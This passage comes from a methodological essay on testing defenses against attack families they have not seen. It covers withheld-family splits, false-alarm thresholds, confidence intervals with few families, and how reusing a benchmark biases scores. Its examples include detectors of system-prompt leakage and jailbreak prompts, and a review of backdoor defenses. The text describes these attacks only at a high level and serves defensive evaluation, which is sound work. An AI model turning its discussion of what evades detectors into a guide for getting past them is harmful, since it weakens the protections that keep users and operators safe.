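| Fixed development and test families | 11 | The result depends on one division |
| Cutoff by date | 11 | Later attacks may be of old kinds |

None of these designs uses the withheld attacks to choose settings, so each can give a valid result for the defense it tests. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* uses the second design, dividing the remaining families 80/20 into training and validation data.

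Testers should not choose a development family for its resemblance to the withheld one. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) sets aside one environment for choosing settings. In some of its experiments, a misleading correlation has a strength in that environment between its strengths in training and in the test. Researchers can arrange this when they add the correlation to the data themselves, but a defender facing an unknown attack cannot know which family would fall between it and the training attacks.

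Withholding several families at once also keeps researchers from tailoring a defense's settings to each family, because the same settings have to work against all of them. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* deliberately chose settings on the test data and measured how much accuracy rose. When one group of settings had to serve three test domains instead of one, the rise shrank by 35% to 79%. Sharing settings only reduces the leak from the test data, so researchers should still choose settings on other data.

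When attacks are split by date, researchers can choose settings on the latest attacks before the cutoff, retrain on everything up to the cutoff, and score the defense once on the attacks that came after it.

### The 2023 ImageNet-UA division

The 2023 revision of ImageNet-UA, for example, uses a fixed division. Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues assembled nineteen attacks and reserved eight core attacks for scoring. They chose these eight because they were diverse and worked well against models of different sizes. Elastic, JPEG, Snow and Gabor came from the earlier benchmark. The other four are Wood, which overlays a pattern of rings; Glitch, which cuts the image into bars and shifts their colors; Kaleidoscope, which adds colored polygons; and Pixel, which makes the image blocky.

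The remaining eleven attacks are for tuning defenses. A developer can build ten versions of a defense, compare them on those eleven, and run only the winner on the core attacks. The final score is plain accuracy averaged over the eight:

$$\mathrm{UA2}=\frac{1}{8}\sum_{A}\mathrm{Acc}(A,\varepsilon_A,f)$$

Here $\varepsilon_A$ is a fixed size for each attack. The benchmark defines low, medium and high sizes, and the main results use medium. The 2019 score is relative to a defender who knew the attack in advance, but UA2 is not, so the two scores aren't comparable.

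The 2019 benchmark had no such development set. Kang and colleagues advised against adversarial training on their six reserved attacks but did not name other attacks for choosing settings. A developer with ten versions to compare would have been tempted to use the six reserved attacks. The eleven development attacks remove that temptation with almost no extra effort, and adding them is probably the most useful change for anyone designing a similar suite.

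The division between development and core attacks has two weaknesses. First, Fog is a development attack and Snow is a core attack, but both simulate weather by covering parts of the image, so tuning against Fog may help more with Snow than with a new kind of attack. Second, Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues also suggest using the eleven development attacks for a fuller evaluation of new techniques. That is reasonable for a defense that wasn't tuned on them, but a developer can't use them to both tune and evaluate the same defense.

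### Thresholds and false alarms

A detector gives each input a score and raises an alarm if the score is above a threshold. The cleanest way to set the threshold uses benign data alone. If $g(x)$ is the detector's score for input $x$, $C$ is a set of benign calibration inputs and $\alpha$ is the acceptable rate of false alarms, then

$$\tau_\alpha = Q_{1-\alpha}\big(\{g(x): x\in C\}\big)$$

where $Q_{1-\alpha}$ is the value that a share $1-\alpha$ of the scores do not exceed. For a budget of 1%, the threshold is the 99th percentile. Zaro takes it from 20,000 benign records, resets it after retraining in each fold, and checks it on 40,000 other records. On a random split, the measured false-alarm rate was within 0.1 points of the target. When the test traffic came from later in time, it rose to between 1.4% and 1.6%.

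This calculation uses no attacks, so it can't leak information about the withheld family. Researchers can also tune the threshold on the remaining attack families and benign data, as the sequential-entropy study did. The threshold then depends on how clearly the known attacks stand out. If they stand out very clearly, it may be too high to catch subtler attacks.

The benign data have to resemble what the detector will see in use. *Beyond AUROC* set thresholds on a curated collection of instructions to give a 5% false-alarm rate. On prompts from real chatbot users, the detector MTK's false-alarm rate was 11.6% to 27.2%, depending on the model. Thresholds that are too low also inflate the detection rate. With the curated threshold on the Mistral model, the detector GradSafe caught 75.4% of attacks but flagged 30.4% of real users' harmless prompts. With a threshold set on real users' prompts,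 its false-alarm rate fell to about 5%, and it caught 35.0% of attacks.

Researchers should report recall, the share of attacks caught, beside the false-alarm rate they actually measured, because a small difference in that rate can accompany a large difference in recall. With Llama-2, MTK's recall on SAA attacks went from 11.4% to 100% as its false-alarm rate rose from 5.4% to 7.6%.

A single combined score can hide a complete failure to detect the withheld attacks. *Multi-Level Distributional Entropy from Flow Summary Statistics for Explainable Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) withheld two attack families at once, containing 159 attacks in total. Its detectors caught none of them, yet their weighted F1 stayed above 0.97 because 99.9% of the test traffic was benign.

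Each detector also needs one threshold for all the families in a fold. *Gate AI* (Goehausen and Sousa, 2026), a company's evaluation of its own detector, criticizes tuning a separate threshold for each benchmark. It uses one threshold across 16 benchmarks, with at most 1% false alarms. When Goehausen and Sousa compare their detector with a competitor, they reset the threshold to match the competitor's published false-alarm rate, which makes the comparison fairer. But they choose the common threshold using the same held-out data on which they report results. The bias is probably small, because they choose only one number using 12,111 samples. In a withheld-family test, though, the threshold would have to come from other data.

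If a pretrained detector isn't retrained for each fold, its results may be the same in every fold. *Escalate or Close* adjusts such detectors only by rescaling their scores, which keeps the scores in the same order, and by setting a threshold on benign data, so the same requests set off an alarm whichever attack family the researchers withhold.

### Defenses trained into the model

Adversarial training and refusal training change the model itself, so they usually have no alarm threshold to set. The equivalent of a false alarm is a mistake on an ordinary image or a refusal of a harmless request. Researchers should report the rate of these errors for every fold, because a language model that refuses every request would also resist every jailbreak.

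If the attack is a search procedure, it has to run again on each fold's retrained model. Images attacked using an earlier model may not fool the new one, which would then look more robust than it is. The tester should also set the attack's strength in advance. Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues searched for effective settings for each of their attacks and gave the attacks full access to the model. A developer who uses robust accuracy to decide when to stop training should measure it against a training or development attack.

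### Training on every family is a different test

Researchers sometimes train one detector on all the attack families and then report a separate score for each. The results table looks just like one from a leave-one-threat-out test, but the detector was trained on every family in it. Readers can check for this by counting the trained models, because a test that withholds six families one at a time needs six retrained defenses.

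In *NeuroTrace*, Ben Hmida, Khan and colleagues (2026) record how signals pass through an image classifier as a graph, and train a second network to tell graphs of attacked images from graphs of clean ones. They trained this detector on six attacks together and scored it on each, with accuracy between 99.75% and 100%. They state that this does not test generalization to unseen attacks, call it "multi-attack robustness", and avoid the term "attack-agnostic". The rows of their results table are still labeled "Transfer", which could mislead someone who reads only the table.

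Three of the attacks are white-box, meaning the attacker uses the classifier's internal gradients, and three are black-box, meaning the attacker sees only its outputs. In a separate test of transfer, Ben Hmida and colleagues trained on one group and tested on the other, withholding three attacks at a time. Accuracy was between 96.67% and 100%.

This is a real withheld-attack test, but a fairly easy one. All six attacks could change each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, more than nine times the 8/255 limit common in image studies, so the detector may partly be recognizing large changes, whichever attack made them. The published percentages are also consistent with test sets of only 30 attacked and 30 clean images. If so, a single false alarm would be a 3.3% rate, already above the 1% rate at which Ben Hmida and colleagues report recall.

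### Synthetic data and fixed features

If a defense generates some of its own training data, the withheld family can also leak into training through that data. *EVAX* (Mirbagher Ajorpaz, Moghimi and colleagues, 2022) handled this well. Its detector looks for attacks such as Spectre and Meltdown, which steal secrets through side effects of the way processors speed up their work. It reads 145 hardware counters, multiplies each by a learned weight and raises an alarm if the sum is high enough. Much of its training data comes from a generator network, which learns to produce realistic counter readings for each type of attack by trying to fool a second network.

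In each fold, the researchers remove every sample of one attack before choosing the model or training the generator. They then produce 257,066 new synthetic attack samples and retrain the detector's weights. If they had trained the generator once on all the attacks, its output would have carried the withheld attack's patterns into the training data even after they removed that attack's real samples.

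Spectre-type attacks first obtain a secret and then transmit it, often with an older technique that appears in the training data as a separate attack. EVAX's tests leave out samples from this second phase, so recognizing the older technique doesn't count toward the detector's score.

The 145 counters stay the same in every fold, and the researchers evidently chose at least some of them with the withheld attacks in mind. EVAX builds on an earlier detector, *PerSpectron* (Mirbagher-Ajorpaz, Pokam and colleagues, 2020), which uses 106 counters selected from 1,159 for their correlation with particular attacks. Those attacks included Meltdown, two kinds of Spectre, Flush+Flush, Flush+Reload and Prime+Probe, all of which are in EVAX's collection. EVAX appears to keep the 106 counters and adds 39 more. The researchers derived twelve of the 39 from the generator's internal structure, and the paper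 does not describe repeating that step without the withheld attack.

So when EVAX withholds Meltdown, the weights are retrained without it, but the choice of what to measure already reflects it. The effect on the scores is unknown. That choice didn't make every withheld attack detectable, since MicroScope, Leaky Buddies and SMotherSpectre still evaded detection when withheld. EVAX caught at least 99% of each after training on them.

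The counters are part of the processor, and a manufacturer can't rewire chips already in use each time a new attack appears. This is a practical reason to keep the counters fixed, but only for attacks that appeared after the counters were chosen. For older attacks, the researchers could repeat the selection inside each fold, using only the remaining attacks, and compare the scores with those from the fixed set. A large drop would mean that the original scores depended heavily on having used the withheld attack to choose the counters.

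## Reading the results when there are only a few families

A leave-one-threat-out test with only a few families can use thousands of prompts and still give little information about how a defense will perform on a new attack family. Attacks in one family work the same way, so a defense that stops one will usually stop many of the others. Adding prompts therefore makes each family's score more precise, but we need more families to estimate how much scores vary between them.

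### A worked example with six families

Suppose a researcher tests a detector on 1,000 prompts from each of six withheld families, and it catches 85% of the attacks on average. If the researcher treats the 6,000 results as independent, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.85\times 0.15/6000}$, or about 0.5 points, and the 95% confidence interval is 85% plus or minus 0.9 points. That margin is far too small for new families, though it may be reasonable for new prompts from the same six.

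To estimate performance on new families, the researcher should treat each family's score as one observation. Let $K$ be the number of families and $s$ the standard deviation between their scores, here 15 points:

$$\mathrm{SE}=\frac{s}{\sqrt{K}}=\frac{15}{\sqrt{6}}\approx 6.1,\qquad 85\pm 2.57\times 6.1\approx 85\pm 16$$

The multiplier 2.57 comes from the t-distribution with five degrees of freedom. It is larger than the usual 1.96 because six scores give only a rough estimate of $s$. The interval runs from 69% to 101%. Its upper limit is impossible because the formula is only approximate when scores are close to 100%.

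Survey statisticians measure this loss of information with the design effect. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, gives the formula as $1+\rho(\bar n-1)$, where $\bar n$ is the number of results per group and $\rho$ is the correlation between results in the same group. In the example, $\rho$ is about $0.15^2/(0.85\times 0.15)\approx 0.18$, so the design effect is about 177. The 6,000 prompts therefore give about as much information as $6{,}000/177\approx 34$ prompts that each came from a different family. Ten times as many prompts from the same six families would still be equivalent to only about 34.

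Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends clustered standard errors, which allow for this kind of correlation. On DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, the clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one. But DROP has 588 groups, and the method tends to understate uncertainty when there are few. *GYROval* cites a usual minimum of about 50 groups. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated small tests and found that even clustered intervals contained the true value less often than they should. With six families, a t-interval on the six family scores is simple and at least allows for the small number of families.

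The interval of plus or minus 16 points is for the average over many families, and a single new family could be much further from 85%. Under the same assumptions, the 95% range for one new family is plus or minus $2.57\times 15\times\sqrt{1+1/6}$, or about 42 points. A rougher estimate doesn't assume a bell curve. If the next family is drawn at random from the same population as the six, it has a one in seven chance of scoring below all of them. Researchers would need about 37 families with the same spread to reduce the margin on the average to 5 points.

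### Why the folds are not independent

The calculation treats the six scores as independent, but they aren't. Any two of the six defenses share four of their five training families, and usually all of their harmless training data. Each family is also used for testing in one fold and for training in the other five. Kisielewicz and colleagues make a similar point about their own test of web-attack detectors, where the folds share most of the attacks used to set one kind of threshold.

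The folds can share errors because they share data. If the harmless prompts used to set thresholds happen to be unusual, all six thresholds will be too high and all six scores too low. The spread between the scores won't reveal this, because they all shift together. Even a correlation of 0.1 between folds would raise the proper margin in the example from 16 points to about 20, and you can't estimate that correlation from one run of the test.

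Another common method is to draw whole families at random, with replacement, thousands of times and measure how much the average varies. *Beyond Detection* (2026), a test of language models as a defense against social engineering, does this with 20 families of scenarios. The method keeps related prompts together, but it doesn't correct for a small number of families. In the worked example it would give a margin of about 11 points, which is too small.

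No method can correct for how researchers chose the families. They usually test published, named attacks with released code, which are not a random sample of future attacks. *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (2026) has 12 families of coding problems and treats its intervals only as a measure of stability across those families. *AGIBenchmark* (2026), with three families per group, makes no claim about future tasks and reports each family's exact result beside the summary.

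### Printing every fold

The mean and standard deviation can hide very different results. Here are two sets of scores that both have a mean of 85 and a standard deviation of about 15:

- 96, 94, 92, 90, 82, 56
- 99, 99, 98, 72, 71, 71

The first defense has one serious weakness, which its developer may be able to fix. The second is mediocre against half of the families. Readers can tell the two defenses apart only if the researchers report every score.

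Results should include the worst score as well as the mean because an attacker can choose which family to use. They also need to include the number of families, since the worst of twelve scores will tend to be lower than the worst of four even if the defenses are equally good. They should also give the number of attacks in the worst-scoring fold, because a small fold can produce a very low score by chance.

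Reporting the result for every fold also lets readers check how the average was weighted. *MIRAGE* (2026), a benchmark for predicting how strongly molecules bind to proteins, points out that an average over all items estimates performance on a random item rather than on a random family. In Zaro's study of network intrusion detectors, XGBoost, a detector built from decision trees, caught 40.2% of withheld attacks when every family counted equally, 53.0% when the average covered only the four largest families, and 70.0% when every network record counted equally.

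### Near-perfect scores on four similar families

AdvGuard, the detector in *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks*, caught every attack in three of its four withheld families and 99.9% in the fourth. The formula above gives a mean of 99.98%, plus or minus 0.08 points. The four families are probably less varied than future attacks will be, which would make this result less remarkable than it looks.

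The four attacks find their queries in different ways: one rephrases its requests, one optimizes queries against a substitute model, one trains an agent by trial and error, and one makes random changes to existing prompts. But all four can produce the runs of related queries that AdvGuard is designed to detect. AdvGuard links each query to the most similar earlier one, and its graph classifier starts running once at least 30 queries are linked. The classifier receives the strength and arrangement of the links but not the words of the queries, so attacks that seem quite different to a person may give it almost identical input.

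The withheld-family test was also easier than normal use. Half of the test cases in each fold were attacks, and each case was a ready-made graph. When the researchers instead mixed attack queries into ordinary traffic, with one attack for every nine harmless queries, recall ranged from 91.1% to 100%.

If each family instead counts as a single pass or failure, AdvGuard passed four out of four. The Wilson interval for its pass rate runs from 51% to 100%. Bowyer and colleagues recommend this interval for small samples because it still has width at a perfect score. Four passes are therefore compatible with failure on nearly half of future families, even if the four were a random sample.

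The study is good evidence that AdvGuard can catch new attacks that send many similar queries. For attacks that need only one or two queries, AdvGuard relies on a separate stage that checks single queries. In tests, that stage caught at least 95% of direct extraction requests but only 69% of attacks in multi-turn conversations. A fifth fold with an attack that succeeds in one or two queries would be more informative than several more folds like the first four.

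### Altered attacks and new attacks

Developers sometimes test an intrusion detector on altered versions of known attacks and treat the result as evidence about new ones. Zaro's November 2026 study compares the two directly. It originally used altered attacks in place of new ones and withheld real families only to check that substitution, which failed the check.

The alterations change 42 of the 82 measurements in each network record, limited to ones an attacker can influence, such as packet size and timing. The second column below gives the lowest detection rate under any alteration method when the changes at most roughly double a typical measurement. The last two columns are for withheld families. The margins are t-intervals across the six families, calculated from the published scores.

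| Detector | Altered known attacks caught (%) | Withheld families, average caught (%) | Worst family (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 99.7 | 76.2 ± 25 | 48.1 |
| XGBoost | 99.7 | 40.2 ± 48 | 4.2 |
| Convolutional network | 90.9 | 25.8 ± 40 | 0.0 |
| FT-Transformer | 94.6 | 22.8 ± 40 | 2.3 |

Zaro's own intervals are much narrower because they measure variation across five random seeds, with the same six families each time. For the random forest, the gap between the two kinds of detection is 23.5 points, plus or minus 7.5 across seeds. The margin across families is about 25 points, so the data can't rule out a small average gap for this detector on a wider range of attacks.

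The study still supports its main conclusion that resistance to altered attacks doesn't guarantee detection of new ones. A few clear counterexamples are enough to show this, and one is that XGBoost caught only 4.2% of the withheld password-guessing attacks. The size of the gap is much less certain. A second dataset gave gaps of 16 to 68 points, but its six families have the same names as the six in the first dataset, so it adds a new network and no new kinds of attack. Results for the same family can also differ between datasets. In the second, XGBoost caught all of the withheld password-guessing attacks.

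Zaro also asked whether the more resistant detectors were better at catching new families. The rank correlation across the four detectors was 0.60, with a p-value of 0.21. Treating the 20 combinations of detector and seed as independent would have given a p-value below 0.001. Zaro rejects that calculation, which is the same mistake as counting prompts instead of families.

Comparisons between detectors can be more precise than their separate margins suggest. Miller recommends calculating the difference on each question before averaging, and the same method works with families. The random forest leads XGBoost by an average of 36 points, with a margin of about 31. Treating the two sets of scores as unrelated would widen that margin to about 49, and the lead would look as if it could be due to chance.

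### Screening models on withheld web attacks

Kisielewicz and colleagues, also in November 2026, tested fast models that screen every request to a website and forward suspicious ones to a slower, more careful examiner. Each model could forward about 5% of harmless requests. The table shows the share of each withheld family that three of the models forwarded. The researchers trained ModernBERT, a small language model, on the other six families and used Jev, a commercial model, without training it. The n-gram model learns from short sequences of characters.

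| Withheld family | Attacks in test | Jev (%) | ModernBERT (%) | N-gram model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-site scripting | 2,839 | 100 | 98 | 88 |
| Path traversal | 2,858 | 99 | 56 | 3 |
| Command execution | 1,162 | 98 | 98 | 86 |
| SQL injection | 427 | 99 | 94 | 68 |
| Log4Shell | 104 | 100 | 82 | 36 |
| XML external entities | 35 | 100 | 100 | 94 |
| Shellshock | 23 | 100 | 100 | 91 |

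ModernBERT's results are close to those in the worked example, with a mean of 90%, a standard deviation of 16 points and a margin of about 15 points. Most of the spread comes from path traversal, where the attacker uses sequences such as "../" to reach private files. Without that family, the mean would be 95%.

The study gives strong evidence that withholding path traversal caused the failure. When path traversal was in the training data, ModernBERT passed on 99.8% of the same requests it handled poorly when the family was withheld. This comparison doesn't depend on having many families. The size of the failure is less stable. Over ten training runs with the same data and settings, ModernBERT passed on between 50% and 81% of withheld traversal attacks, although every run caught at least 98.4% of familiar attacks.

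The high scores should be read with more caution. An encoded opening parenthesis appears in 67% to 100% of the attacks in four of the families but in only 0.2% of harmless requests, so a detector can use it to recognize a withheld attack without having learned how the attack works, as with the dataset markers that Fomin found. After the researchers decoded the requests and retrained the n-gram model, its score on withheld cross-site scripting fell from 88% to 15%. ModernBERT's score barely changed, so that score evidently depended on something else.

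Jev did well on every family, but its developer hasn't disclosed its training data, which may include attacks from all seven. It also passed the test on each of the nine exploits published after its release. That is encouraging, but the 95% lower bound on its pass rate is only 66%, and the nine exploits belong to known classes of attack.

### Choosing a setting on the test fold

The comparison in *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* shows how selection can affect a result even when no attack leaks into training. The paper's detector tracks the model's uncertainty about each next token and raises an alarm if that uncertainty stays high for long enough. The paper compares it with a simpler sliding-window detector.

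In ordinary cross-validation, with all five attack families in both training and test data, the new detector had the higher F1 on all six language models, by between 0.001 and 0.08. With families withheld, its advantage depended on a setting called slack, which controls how quickly small rises in uncertainty add up:

| Families in the test | New detector, standard slack (0) | New detector, sensitive slack (−0.5) | Rival, best window for each fold |
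|---|---|---|---|
| Three | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Four | 0.45 | 0.49 | 0.47 |
| Five | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.48 |

The last column favors the rival because the rival's window width was the best of five for each withheld family and language model. A defender facing an unknown attack couldn't choose the width this way.

One of the two sources of bias here is luck. If five settings are equally good and their errors are independent, the best measured score will exceed the true one by about 1.2 standard errors on average. The errors are probably correlated, because every window uses the same prompts, so the actual bias should be smaller. More prompts would reduce it further.

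Choosing the best window for each family after seeing the results also raises the average through tailoring, and using more prompts doesn't remove this effect. Suppose one window scores 0.50 on family A and 0.40 on family B, while another scores 0.40 and 0.50. Each window averages 0.45, but choosing the better one for each family gives an average of 0.50, even with no measurement error.

Because the selection helps the rival, a win for the new detector is more convincing, and its narrow loss at the standard setting is less convincing. At the sensitive setting, the new detector won by 0.02 to 0.03. But this setting had given the best F1 in the ordinary tests, which included all five families, so some selection favored the new detector too. Neither method therefore has a demonstrated advantage on unseen families. To settle the question, the researchers would have to choose both the window and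 the slack in each fold using only the families that weren't withheld.

The table has fewer independent results than it seems to. Its three rows reuse the same attacks, and testing five families on six language models gives 30 folds from only five families. The same selection bias can build up when researchers choose among many defenses or papers by their scores on one suite.

F1 also depends on the proportion of attacks in the test, so the low scores don't necessarily mean that the detectors failed on new attacks. A detector that catches 80% of attacks and flags 20% of harmless prompts has an F1 of 0.80 when there are 1,012 of each. With 200 attacks and 1,012 harmless prompts, its F1 is 0.57. The families have between 100 and 312 attacks each, so much of the drop in F1 from ordinary cross-validation could come from the changed proportions.

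### Questions for a reviewer

If a defense scores close to 100% on every withheld family, a reviewer should ask:

- Do the families look different to the detector, or only to the people who named them? The answer depends on what the detector measures.
- Can a trivial rule do as well? In the original format of the web attacks, a classifier that never saw the attack text could separate attacks from harmless requests perfectly. After Kisielewicz and colleagues placed the attacks inside real requests, it did no better than chance.
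- What share of attacks does the detector catch at a realistic false-alarm rate? On withheld port scans, XGBoost had an AUC of 0.949 in Zaro's study but caught only 10% of attacks at 1% false alarms.
- Could the model have met these attacks in pretraining?

If the scores vary widely between families, the useful questions are different:

- How many attacks are in the worst fold? One of Zaro's families had only 32 test records per seed.
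- Does the failure persist when the researchers retrain the defense? Zaro's random forest caught 81% to 85% of withheld port scans with two seeds and 23% to 26% with the other three.
- Does the defense catch the family when it is in the training data? If not, the detector may be measuring the wrong things, and the low score isn't specifically a failure to generalize.
- How much does the average change if one family is left out, or if larger families count for more?

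## How repeated use turns a held-out suite into a tuning target

A held-out suite gives its least biased result the first time anyone uses it. After that, researchers know which defenses scored well, and that knowledge can influence how they design the next one even if nobody trains on the suite. This contamination is harder to spot than a leaked example, because every paper can truthfully report that the test attacks were not used in training.

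### How scores get back into the design

The simplest way to tune a defense to a held-out suite is to build ten versions, score them all on the suite and submit the best. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, list less obvious ways, including selecting features, deciding when to stop training, and any judgment an analyst makes after seeing a score. The usual confidence interval for a held-out score assumes that the model is independent of the held-out data, and any of these choices can break that assumption.

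A team can also pick up this bias from someone else's paper. Suppose it adopts a loss function because an earlier defense that used it did well on the suite. Even if the team then runs the suite only once, at the very end, the result is biased, because the loss function was published partly for its score on the same attacks. Counting the team's own test runs would not reveal this.

Selective publication makes the problem worse. If twenty groups each try an idea and only the three that beat the previous record publish, readers can't correct for the seventeen unpublished failures. The components that other groups can copy will also tend to be the ones with the luckiest scores.

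Finally, a developer can write training attacks that resemble the known test. If the suite contains adversarial snow, for example, they might train on adversarial rain. This breaks no rule, since Kang and colleagues encouraged training on attacks outside their reserved six, and it may be good engineering. But the score on Snow would then be weak evidence of how the defense handles unfamiliar mechanisms.

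Held-out scores remain useful for choosing a defense even when the suite has been used repeatedly. A component that helps against many kinds of attack will tend to score well, so selecting by score will often find it. Repeated use mainly makes the score a less reliable estimate of how good the chosen defense is.

### The ImageNet-UA attacks after 2019

Kang and colleagues reserved six attacks for testing, but they published what worked against those six. They recommended L2 adversarial training as a baseline because of its score on the reserved attacks. They also reported that AugMix, which mixes random alterations of each training image, raised an ordinary ResNet-50's score from 13.2 to 23.2. A developer who adopts either method because of these results is using information from the reserved attacks. This is hard to avoid, because a benchmark without published results would be of little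 use.

Azizmalayeri and Rohban (2021), in *Lagrangian Objective Function Leads to Improved Unforeseen Attack Generalization in Adversarial Training*, tested a new defense partly on these attacks. Ordinary adversarial training limits every image to the same size of change. Their training attack instead looks for the change $\delta$ that solves

$$\max_{\delta}\ \ell(f(x+\delta),y)-\lambda\lVert\delta\rVert_2$$

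where $\ell$ is the classifier's loss and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for large changes. The attack makes larger changes to images that the classifier labels correctly with high confidence.

Azizmalayeri and Rohban tested their defense on "unseen attacks that are widely used in earlier work", including Elastic, JPEG, Fog, Gabor and Snow. The defense had not trained on any of these five, but earlier results on such attacks still influenced the study. For one baseline, they chose JPEG training because earlier papers had found that it generalized better than training on the other attacks. That choice makes the comparison harder for the new defense. The defense builds on PAT, an earlier method with promising results on unseen attacks. Azizmalayeri and Rohban kept PAT's penalty approach but replaced its distance measure with the L2 norm after observing that this improved the results. If they observed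 this on the attacks in the final test, they were using those attacks as development data.

The scores give little evidence that the new defense was fitted to the ImageNet-UA attacks in particular. On ImageNet-100, it beat PAT by an average of 3.2 points over eight unseen attacks. On the four from ImageNet-UA, it led PAT by 1.7 points and plain L-infinity training by only about half a point. Its largest lead over PAT, 10.8 points, was on random noise, which isn't an optimized attack.

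Other papers reused the attacks. *Knowledge Enhanced Machine Learning Pipeline against Diverse Adversarial Attacks* (2021) tested on the same five and also called them unforeseen. *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks* (2022) used JPEG and Elastic to evaluate a new training penalty.

By 2025, researchers were training on some of the attacks in ImageNet-UA. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues, 2025) studies how to update a classifier as new attacks appear, using the eight core attacks from the 2023 revision of ImageNet-UA and four others. Some of its experiments train on Gabor, Snow or JPEG and measure generalization on the remaining attacks. This is a legitimate use, since the study is about attacks that have become known. But its method, which penalizes large differences between the model's outputs on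 clean and attacked images, now has published results on the core attacks. A developer who adopts the method because of those results and then reports a core-attack score as evidence about unforeseen attacks is partly testing the method on the same attacks used to select it.

Kang and colleagues defined an unforeseen attack as one "unknown to the defense designer". By that definition, none of these later tests used unforeseen attacks, because the designers knew about all of them. "Withheld from training" would describe the attacks more accurately.

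### A field that shares a few attacks

Reuse is a bigger concern when a whole field relies on a handful of attacks, as research on backdoors does. In a backdoor attack, someone tampers with a model's training so that it misbehaves whenever the input contains a trigger, such as a small patch in the corner of an image. *SoK: The Last Line of Defense* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defenses from 2018 to 2025. Most of the papers tested one to five attacks. The most common were BadNets and Blend, both from 2017, and the newest of the five most popular attacks dates from 2021. More than 73% of the defenses were tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, two collections of very small images. Only about 58% of the papers considered an attacker who adapts to the defense.

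Abad and colleagues warn that defenses may be overfitted to this narrow set of conditions, and some of their experiments are consistent with this. On CIFAR-100 images, two defenses cut the success rate of simple, localized triggers to 1% or less while keeping the classifier useful. Narcissus, a newer attack that leaves the training labels correct, was much harder to stop. The defenses that did best against it reduced the classifier's accuracy on clean images to below 10%.

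This is weak evidence of reuse contamination, because Narcissus may be a stronger attack. Defenses can also fail against popular attacks. BadNets still succeeded 93.8% of the time against one defense. The review shows that the conditions for contamination exist, but not how much of any published score is due to it.

### A guarantee for defenses fixed in advance

Testing many defenses on one suite does not automatically ruin it. Suppose researchers fix $K$ defenses before the test and draw $n$ test items independently. For any one defense, Hoeffding's inequality says that the chance of the measured score missing the true score by more than $\varepsilon$ is at most $2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. The chance that at least one of the $K$ scores misses by that much is therefore at most $2Ke^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. Setting this equal to a small probability $\delta$ and solving for $\varepsilon$ gives

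$$\varepsilon=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2K/\delta)}{2n}}$$

With probability at least $1-\delta$, all $K$ measured scores are within $\varepsilon$ of their true values. The table gives $\varepsilon$ in percentage points for $\delta=0.05$.

| Defenses fixed in advance | 10,000 independent items | 8 independent families |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | 48 |
| 1,000 | 2.3 | 81 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.0 | Over 100 |

The possible error in the middle column only about doubles as the number of defenses rises from one to a million, because $K$ is inside a logarithm. A large test set can therefore support a great many comparisons if nobody uses the scores to design the defenses.

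The last column applies to claims about new families, where each family counts as one independent item, as in the six-family example. An error of up to 81 points is too large for the bound to be useful. Reducing it to 10 points for 1,000 defenses would take about 530 families drawn at random from the population of future attacks, and no suite comes close to that.

The bound is pessimistic because it assumes nothing about how much scores vary between families, so actual errors will usually be much smaller than 81 points.

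### Why adaptive reuse is worse

The guarantee disappears when researchers use earlier scores to design later defenses. Hubis, Wu and Zhang (2019) give the same bound in *Quantitative Overfitting Management for Human-in-the-loop ML Application Development* and point out that it fails in this case. Hoeffding's inequality requires a defense that doesn't depend on the test items. A second defense built after seeing the first one's score breaks this condition, because a different score might have led the developer to build a different defense. A valid bound then has to cover every defense the developer might have built, which can be vastly more than the number tested.

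Random guessing shows how large the bias can get. If 1,000 classifiers randomly label a test set of 10,000 items, half attacks and half harmless, each has a true accuracy of 50%, but its measured accuracy will typically be off by about half a percentage point.

1. The developer scores all 1,000 classifiers.
2. If a classifier scores below 50%, the developer reverses all its answers, so a score of 49.6% becomes 50.4%. The average score is now about 50.4%.
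3. The developer combines all 1,000 by majority vote.

On a typical test item, about 504 of the 1,000 votes are now expected to be correct. The number of correct votes varies by about 16 from item to item, so an advantage of four votes is enough to make the majority right about 60% of the time. In general, the accuracy on the reused test set is approximately

$$\Phi\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{2K}{\pi n}}\right)$$

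where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. On new data, the combined classifier is still right 50% of the time.

If the developer had reported only the best of the 1,000 classifiers, its score would have been about 51.6%, well within the 2.3-point bound. Combining them makes the bias about six times larger. With 10,000 random classifiers, the vote would score about 79%.

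The developer fixed all 1,000 classifiers beforehand, so the scores affected only the final step here. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) explains that one such round of adaptivity is enough to break the usual guarantee. The number of test items needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of questions when researchers choose the questions in advance, but roughly in proportion to the number of questions when they base them on earlier answers and use ordinary averages.

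Ordinary development can have an effect similar to the one in the random-guessing example. A developer tries hundreds of small changes and keeps each one that raises the held-out score by a fraction of a point. Many of those changes may do nothing against new attacks, yet their lucky gains add up on the reused suite. The example is an extreme case because its classifiers have no real skill. A developer making real progress will pick up useful changes along with the lucky ones.

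The amount of information in the scores also matters. If everything a developer learned from the suite fits into $k$ bits, it can lead to at most $2^k$ different final defenses. Dwork and colleagues use this in their paper on holdout reuse to bound the chance of a misleading result. Combined with Hoeffding's inequality, it gives a maximum error for the final defense of

$$\varepsilon=\sqrt{\frac{k\ln 2+\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

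The majority vote uses one bit per classifier, which records whether it scored above or below 50%. With $k=1{,}000$ and $n=10{,}000$, the bound is about 19 points, and the actual error was 10 points. If the developer used every exact score, at about 13 bits each, the bound would rise to 68 points. Methods such as Thresholdout and the Ladder therefore restrict what each test reveals.

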